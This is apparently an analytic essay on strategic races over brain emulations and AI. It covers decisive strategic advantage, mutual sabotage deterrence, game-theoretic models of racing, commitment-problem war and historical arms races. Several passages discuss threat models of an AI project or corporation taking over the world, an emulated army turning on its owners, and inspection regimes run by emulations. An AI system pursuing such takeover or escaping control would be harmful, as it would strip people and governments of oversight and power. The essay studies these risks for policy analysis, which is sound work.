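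Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can defeat its enemies in most conflicts, perhaps through cyberattacks or better drones, but can't prevent them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also prevent nuclear retaliation, which might require finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that hardly ever failed.

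Suppose a rival has 1,500 warheads ready to use, roughly as many as Russia has. If the leader destroys 99% of them in a surprise attack, fifteen remain. If its defences then have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is still about an 80% chance that at least one gets through. The leader also could not know these percentages in advance, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real arsenal.

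*Nanotechnology and International Security* predicted that nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology weapons were highly refined, and that even then politicians would probably lack the nerve to attack a large arsenal. A country that reached advanced manufacturing first would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order or face a rival with the same abilities. The paper described such a decisive lead as unlikely, since potential targets would be hurrying to catch up. It also argued that starting an unprovoked war, even against a country without nuclear weapons, would repel the leaders of a democracy.

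The United States had a similar lead for a few years after 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs and made close to half of the world's manufactured goods. But it had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it proposed international control of atomic energy rather than attacking the Soviet Union. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan failed when Stalin realised that America's allies could easily outvote his own.

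The same article reports Bostrom's view that much of what stops people from exploiting such an advantage wouldn't stop an artificial system. Most people, for instance, would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Emulations, as copies of people, would presumably start out with the same caution, except for superorganisms. Shulman imagined two nuclear powers, one made up of ordinary self-interested individuals and the other of superorganisms. Either could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Each ordinary individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose a lot of hardware and then rebuild its numbers by copying the survivors.

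If emulations feared death less than humans do, that would weaken deterrence only in a country that emulations governed. Human leaders with emulated soldiers would still fear for their own lives and families. After an attack that destroyed 90% of output, recovery would take 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months at one doubling a month, but only if enough chip factories and power stations survived to grow from. A rival could target those facilities instead of the population.

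### How long a lead would have to be

To dominate the world, the leader would need a decisive strategic advantage. Several countries can already threaten destruction, but none of them rules the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more, because the winner might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

A sudden breakthrough could produce such an advantage, but Hanson expected many projects to advance together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might gain a decisive advantage even then. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the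 world of thirty years earlier. Using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He also noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought leads of that size were fairly common in technology. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose to, but he didn't claim that it would.

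The historical comparisons are rough. If the Germany of 1939 had been transported to 1910, it would have had to fight with whatever fuel and spare parts it brought along, since nobody in 1910 could have sold it more. Its aircraft might have won every battle until those supplies ran out. A leader that still needs foreign suppliers has a similar weakness, however good its weapons are.

By January 2021, Kokotajlo had found a more serious mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose a project has thirty secret ideas and its rival gains ten ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival gains a hundred ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. The faster pace shortens both the lead the project needs and the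 lead it has by the same factor.

At the old pace of ten new ideas a year, a thirty-year lead amounted to 300 ideas. At ten times that pace, a three-year lead amounts to the same number. The project is still only thirty ideas ahead and has to find the other 270 itself. Suppose that 10% of its new ideas come from its own secret research, the rest are public, and its rival has no secrets. At ten times the old pace, the project adds ten secret ideas a year and needs 27 years to find all 270. At a hundred times the old pace, it needs 2.7 years. If 30% of its new ideas are secret, it needs nine years at the slower of these two paces and about eleven months at the faster.

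A faster pace helps the leader by shortening the time it has to keep its secrets, but the leader must also produce a substantial share of all progress in private. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was plausible if one corporation was doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A project with millions of emulated researchers could easily exceed that share, unless its rivals soon had millions too.

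Kokotajlo was also surprised that Christiano agreed with part of his case. Christiano thought a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that he had imagined a corporation taking over the American government rather than fighting it. Both could accept a version of Shulman's scenario in which a state already backs the project.

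### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states would disable a powerful AI project before it succeeded, because it would threaten them whether its owner lost control of the AI or kept it. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage and, if necessary, move on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should try for a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists by default.

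They think a state couldn't protect its project for long. It could put its data centres underground, but construction would then take three to five times as long, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could interfere during construction or threaten something else the state valued. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. It adds that the threats might work without any attacks if governments avoided provocative projects for fear of the response.

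*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires states to act first to stop a rival's research. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government deciding whether to sabotage a laboratory has to judge how close the work is to success. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may be unable to judge this, because important advances can happen in software, which satellites cannot see. States might therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Observers can misjudge even large physical programmes, as the CIA did when it estimated a date for the first Soviet atomic bomb that was almost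 four years too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They recommend that states agree on which projects count as threatening, tell each other how they would respond, and accept inspections so that nobody has to rely on spies. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities.

Emulations would be harder to sabotage in some ways. In Shulman's scenario the state runs them on existing server farms, which look the same from outside whether they run emulations or websites. Once the first cheap emulation works, its owner can store copies in many places, so an attack on one building would destroy machines but not the trained emulations. A rival would have to act before then, when the project might still look like ordinary brain research. It would also have to decide quickly, because emulations running a thousand times faster than people would get about nineteen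 years of thinking done in the week a cabinet might take to approve an operation.

The leader's hardware would still be vulnerable to attack. Disabling 90% of its computers would cut its emulated workforce by 90%, and a rival with more machines might then overtake it. Sabotage can therefore take away the leader's advantage even if the leader still knows how to build emulations.

Shulman said in 2008 that he would rather rely on treaties with inspections than on the good intentions of whoever was ahead. His superorganism paper explains how emulations might carry out the inspections. Two states that distrust each other would form joint monitoring teams of emulations from both sides and give them access to everything. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and the states would regularly restore them to an earlier saved version so they couldn't bring military secrets home. Hendrycks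 and colleagues suggest something similar with AI inspectors that report only whether a site follows the rules. According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, also calls for great openness between American and Chinese AI research.

Shulman's emulated inspectors would let a state admit foreign monitors without giving away its secrets, which is usually the hardest part of an inspection treaty. But each state needs trusted emulations of its own before it can join an inspection team, so this method isn't available while only one state has emulations.

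## Whether expecting conflict creates the race

Governments will sabotage each other's emulation projects, or agree to inspect them, only if they think one project could gain a decisive advantage. Hanson thought this belief could cause a conflict by itself. When Shulman described a state disarming its rivals with loyal emulations, Hanson replied with what he called a "crazy paranoid rant". Its speaker says that the enemy is wholly dedicated to ruling everything and only pretends to be peaceful, so the speaker's own side must never work with the enemy or tolerate internal disagreement. Anyone who believed this would soon behave the way the speaker says the enemy does.

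### Hanson's "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson developed the idea in "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008. Every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest, and any contest as a total war, in which the other side will accept only total victory and whatever helps them hurts us. A group that sees a technology this way will refuse to share it and will put all its resources into growth and fighting. Hanson called this a total tech war, and wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

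Big technologies invite this kind of thinking because they make the ranking less certain, which gives hope to those who are behind and frightens those who are ahead. Hanson thought emulation was the biggest such change he could foresee that was more likely than not to happen. He admitted that a group with a sudden breakthrough might turn it into overwhelming military power if it believed it was in a total war, and that others with good reason to expect this might have to do the same. But he saw nothing in the technology itself that required anyone to act this way. Firms take markets from each other all the time, and the winners rarely spend their gains on hurting the losers, so anyone who expects emulations to be different has to explain why.

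Hanson also thought governments tend to see races where there are none, and to overestimate the benefits of being first. Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, which aimed to build computers that could reason, is a fairly good example. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes, and none of the three countries got the thinking machines it wanted. Hanson asked people who wrote about emulations not to discuss total war in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign of their intentions.

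### Smooth, steep and cliff-like technology

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would never have used such a combative name. He preferred "winner take all", which describes the technology rather than anyone's attitude. He meant a technology that tends to give one group the option of becoming a singleton. He distinguished three cases:

- **Smooth:** Nobody pulls far enough ahead to dominate, even if groups keep their discoveries to themselves.
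- **Steep:** If groups don't share, one of them pulls ahead through something like compound interest and dominates the rest. If they do share, the leader controls only a small part of all progress and can't dominate.
- **Cliff-like:** Even after groups have shared everything up to some date, one of them may make a further discovery that lets it take over. A group might also leave the arrangement, keep reading what the others publish, and win by adding its own secret research.

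Yudkowsky thought expecting conflict could create the race only in the steep case. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI was cliff-like, but he didn't say which case applied to emulations.

Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" means total war, whether the winner shoots the losers or lets them starve. He added that people can come to see anything as winner-take-all just because they expect others to, so Yudkowsky needed to argue from the technology. Yudkowsky objected that he was only writing a computer program, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson compared this to a man stepping on an ant, who isn't trying very hard but may well seem to the ant to be waging total war. If the man announces his plan and has underestimated the ant, he could get badly hurt. A project that says its AI will take over the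 world could therefore start a serious conflict even if the AI couldn't do it.

Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years after the first emulations, while Yudkowsky was describing the last day before an intelligence explosion. Miller expected a long gap between the two, so the technology could develop gradually for years before the explosion. But groups that saw the explosion coming might stop sharing well before it, because anything they shared could help a rival reach it first.

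### The three cases as games

Suppose two groups have emulations, and each must choose to trade or race without knowing the other's choice. A group that trades sells emulated labour and shares its methods. A group that races keeps its methods secret and puts its returns into research and arms. If both trade, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both race, each gets 4. The three cases differ in the payoffs when only one group races.

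| Technology | Racing against a trader pays | Trading against a racer pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 8 | 5 | Always trade |
| Steep | 8 | 0 | Trade if the other group is less than one-third likely to race |
| Cliff-like | 1,000 | 0 | Always race |

(Yudkowsky used 10 and 1,000 as the payoffs for an unfriendly AI choosing between trade and taking over the universe.)

In the steep case, if q is the chance that the other group races, trading yields 10(1 − q) on average and racing yields 8(1 − q) + 4q, so racing is better when q is above one third. If each group thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will race, both trade and get 10. If a series of alarming articles then raises that estimate to 40%, both race and get 4, and the articles seem to have been right. This is the self-fulfilling war that Hanson describes. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after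 a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

Peace becomes more fragile as racing becomes more tempting. If the payoff from racing against a trader were 9.5 instead of 8, each group should race once it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Having more groups can also make peace more fragile. Suppose a group has ten rivals, each with an independent 4% chance of racing, and one racer is enough to ruin everyone who trades. The chance that at least one rival races is about 34%, which is just enough to make trading a mistake at the original payoff of 8. If there were dozens of projects, as Hanson expected, each would have more rivals that might race.

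In the smooth case, a group should trade even if it is certain that the other will race, because it gets 5 by trading and only 4 by racing. Hanson was therefore wrong to suggest that belief alone can start a total war over any technology. His advice about careless talk matters most in the steep case. In the smooth case, a scare wastes some money, but the groups that ignore it do better. In the cliff case, careful talk won't prevent a race, although it might delay one if governments haven't noticed the cliff.

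The cliff-like case is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Miller had predicted such a dilemma between the American and Chinese militaries in "Billion Dollar Bots". He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try and the Americans could take their time, but he doubted this because China was growing so fast.

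This happens with any payoff above 10 for racing against a trader, not just 1,000, if the other payoffs stay the same. The game therefore depends on what the groups want as well as on the technology. A government that mainly wants its people to be rich and safe might value ruling the world at 9, and one with an ideology to spread might value it at 50. With the same emulations, only the first has a reason to trade with a rival it trusts.

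Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what strategic situation the technology would create. A group that trades with a racer loses little if methods leak quickly and research has diminishing returns, but it may lose everything if a few weeks of secret research can produce an unbeatable army.

Shulman's preference for treaties with inspections makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because inspections reduce the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a group that cheats gets 4 if inspectors catch it, because the other group then races too. Keeping the treaty is then the better choice only if inspectors catch at least 99.4% of cheats when the prize is 1,000, or 62.5% when it is 20.

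Inspectors might struggle to reach even the lower figure. In a summary of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, whereas nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials. A country that secretly broke the treaty and succeeded might also be too strong for anyone to punish. An online discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, includes a passage from Miller's later book in which an American president considers mutual monitoring with China. He gives up the idea because each country would show the inspectors a fake programme and keep the real one secret.

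### How war can follow without mistaken fears

If emulations create a stag hunt, the groups might avoid a race by talking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can be uninformative in a game like the steep one. A group that plans to race gets 8 if the other trades and only 4 if the other also races, so it will promise to trade, just as a group that plans to trade would. The other group therefore learns nothing from the promise. It would learn more from something hard to fake, such as access to the project's accounts and computers.

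Fearon asked why leaders who understand each other perfectly might still fight. War destroys things, so there is always some peaceful way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is about to become stronger may be unable to bind itself to that division. This commitment problem can cause a war even if nobody has misjudged anyone's intentions.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when this happens. Let d be the share of the disputed wealth that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning will increase if the other state waits. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state will attack when

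Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose an emulation leader and its rival are dividing an income of $100 billion a year. Today each would have a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the income. If the rival attacks now, it can expect $40 billion a year on average. If it waits a few months, the leader's emulations will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. War would then be worth $72 billion a year to the leader, so it won't accept less than that in peace. The rival could keep at most $28 billion, and only $8 billion if the leader bargained hard, so it does better by attacking now. The formula gives the same result, since the 0.4 shift in the chance of winning times the 0.8 of income that survives a war is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 destroyed.

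A permanent equal split would give each side $50 billion a year, which is better for both than fighting today. The leader would gladly promise such a split, but the rival knows that once the leader was stronger, it could insist on $72 billion. Even if the leader has no plan to attack anyone, the rival may attack now because, as Fearon writes of a declining state, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

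Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it act more aggressively in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon didn't think this was enough to cause the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them more willing to risk war.

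The United States faced a similar decision before 1949, while it had a nuclear monopoly that it knew would end. Miller mentioned that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated attacking the Soviet Union first, but the United States did not attack. A war would have been enormously destructive, so Powell's condition may not have held. Public opinion, which the model leaves out, probably mattered too.

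The condition also suggests that a rival is much more likely to sabotage server farms than to start a nuclear war. If war would destroy at least half of what the states are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. This rules out most nuclear wars between states that reason in this way. If sabotage would destroy only 5%, though, the rival has a reason to attack when it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise by just over five percentage points. But the calculation assumes that the attack permanently settles the conflict. Sabotage that only delayed the leader by a few months would be worth less, and the leader might retaliate.

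The speed of the change also matters. If the leader's advantage took thirty years to develop, the leader could offer the rival generous terms in the meantime, and a government that mainly cared about the next decade might accept them. If the advantage takes only a few months to develop, the leader has too little time to compensate the rival for what it will lose. This helps answer Hanson's question about why emulations should differ from other big technologies. Railways and electricity also changed which countries were powerful, but rival countries had decades to adapt.

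The leader could avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. In the example, the leader could give its rival enough hardware and emulations to keep its own future chance of winning at 70% instead of 90%. The rival could then expect up to $44 billion a year from peace, compared with $40 billion from war. The leader would get at least $56 billion a year, which is also more than it would get from war. Even a selfish leader might therefore share its technology, but it would have to do so before the rival decided to attack.

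A large advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose each side has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first, and war again destroys 20% of the $100 billion at stake. Each side can then expect $52 billion from attacking first, so a peace that satisfied both would need $104 billion. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

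### Racing teams and safety

After the 2008 debate, Shulman returned to arms races in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

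A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

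| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

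Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance about capabilities is always safest in their model. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. This creates a problem for Shulman's inspected treaties, because inspectors who told each side exactly how far the other had got might make a race more dangerous. Inspectors who reported only on compliance, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would avoid some of this danger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

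The model gives some support to Hanson's argument about attitudes, because the same technology is much safer when the teams don't mind losing to each other. Shareholders who own parts of several emulation firms would have little reason to mind if one lost to another. If calling the competition a total war raises enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1, the risk with five teams that know nothing about capabilities rises from 20% to 60%. But enmity is an input to the model, so the model can't show whether such talk raises it.

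The model also fits emulations less well than AI. It assumes a disaster harms every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If an emulation project skips its tests and its emulated engineers go mad, most of the harm will probably fall on those engineers and their owner, and rivals might even benefit. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race more like this, in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a personal setback, so even a selfish project has a reason to be careful. That incentive wouldn't protect anyone from an emulated army that turned on its owners and then on everyone else.

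### When danger discourages racing

Later models differ on whether a shared danger would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the usual advice for risky investments, to wait when a mistake would be very damaging, fails in a race to build human-level AI, because a catastrophe would hurt a country whether that country or its rival caused it. The risk therefore cancels out of each side's decision, and the fear of coming second drives both. This reasoning is sound if the rival will build the AI anyway and is no more likely to do so safely, but it is much weaker if one side's restraint would persuade the other to slow down.

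Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If winning would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to start a war before anyone wins. The winner might also lose control of its AI or damage its own democracy. They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

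Their reasoning can turn the cliff-like game into the steep one. Suppose winning is worth 20, but racing against a trader has a 60% chance of causing a war or accident that leaves the racer with nothing. Racing is then worth 8 on average, less than the 10 from mutual trade. If winning were worth 1,000, the chance of ruin would have to exceed 99% to make racing worth less than trade. Katzke and Futerman wouldn't accept that a prize could be worth so much more than a safe peace, because they assume that states care most about survival.

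*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low enough, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model choose their safety only once. Firms that compete over several years can respond to what they see each other do, which makes that information more useful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

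In these models, emulation owners have less reason for restraint than AI developers do. A rival might attack either, but the first emulations would be copies of people and less likely than AI to cause an accident that threatened everyone. An emulation race might therefore be safer than an AI race and, for that reason, harder to stop.

### Real and imagined rivals

Countries have sometimes raced against rivals who were far behind. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it could be used in bombs. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable then, but in 1942 the German army gave up on building one in time for the war. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project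 once he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany and the United States would have been at war without the fear of a German bomb, but that fear created a project that continued after the original reason for it had gone.

The "missile gap" fits Hanson's argument better. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about how fast his factories were making them. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four. The United States had already begun a large expansion and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built more than a thousand missiles. By overestimating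 the Soviet force, the United States probably helped cause the buildup it feared, although the Soviet Union might have built many of those missiles anyway.

In other cases, restraint probably wouldn't have worked. In 1949 a group of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended that the United States not rush to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, the Soviet programme would have continued whatever the United States did, and careful language would have made no difference.

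The United States did show restraint with biological weapons when President Nixon gave them up in 1969. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. This history supports Shulman's view that treaties need inspections. But the Soviet Union gained very little from cheating, because American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so trading against a racer turned out to be fairly safe, as in the smooth game.

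Better information can also lead to war. Powell describes how Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that no concessions they were willing to make would ever satisfy him, and they went to war because of this better understanding. When Hanson asked people to imagine the choices of leaders who thought war was unlikely, Miller said it made him think of Neville Chamberlain.

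We can't tell from these few cases how often races begin by mistake. Most of them also involve weapons, which governments already expected to use against each other. Emulations would have many peaceful uses, so more people would have a reason to keep trading. But their military uses would be harder to spot, and a government might not know whether a rival's million new engineers were designing games or missiles.

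### Whether talk of an AI race changes behaviour

AI developers and governments now talk openly about a race, but researchers have argued about the effects of this talk much more than they have measured them, so it doesn't yet offer much of a test of Hanson's warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. This is a plausible account of what people would do if they believed in a race, but it doesn't show how much of their belief comes from hearing others talk about one.

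The behaviour of AI companies is just as hard to interpret. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites several safety researchers who resigned from leading AI laboratories in 2024 because they thought release dates were taking priority over safety. Their employers may have hurried because they believed they were racing for control of the future, or because a competitor was about to release a product, which makes ordinary firms rush too. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether companies behave differently when people describe the same competition in less warlike terms.

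*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes one small piece of evidence from the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States wouldn't prevent the development of advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. They seem to have reached this conclusion without much prompting, which suggests that avoiding the subject in public wouldn't keep it from soldiers for long. But the conversation was about how powerful AI could become, so it may also have started them thinking about a race.

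Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview, reports her guest's view that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. He points out that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and thinks the two countries are really competing over whose armed forces can learn to use it. If he is right, several years of talk about a race haven't yet produced the military spending we might expect from Hanson's theory. But private companies pay for most AI development, so belief in a race could change what they build, and what governments allow them to build, without much effect on the defence budget.
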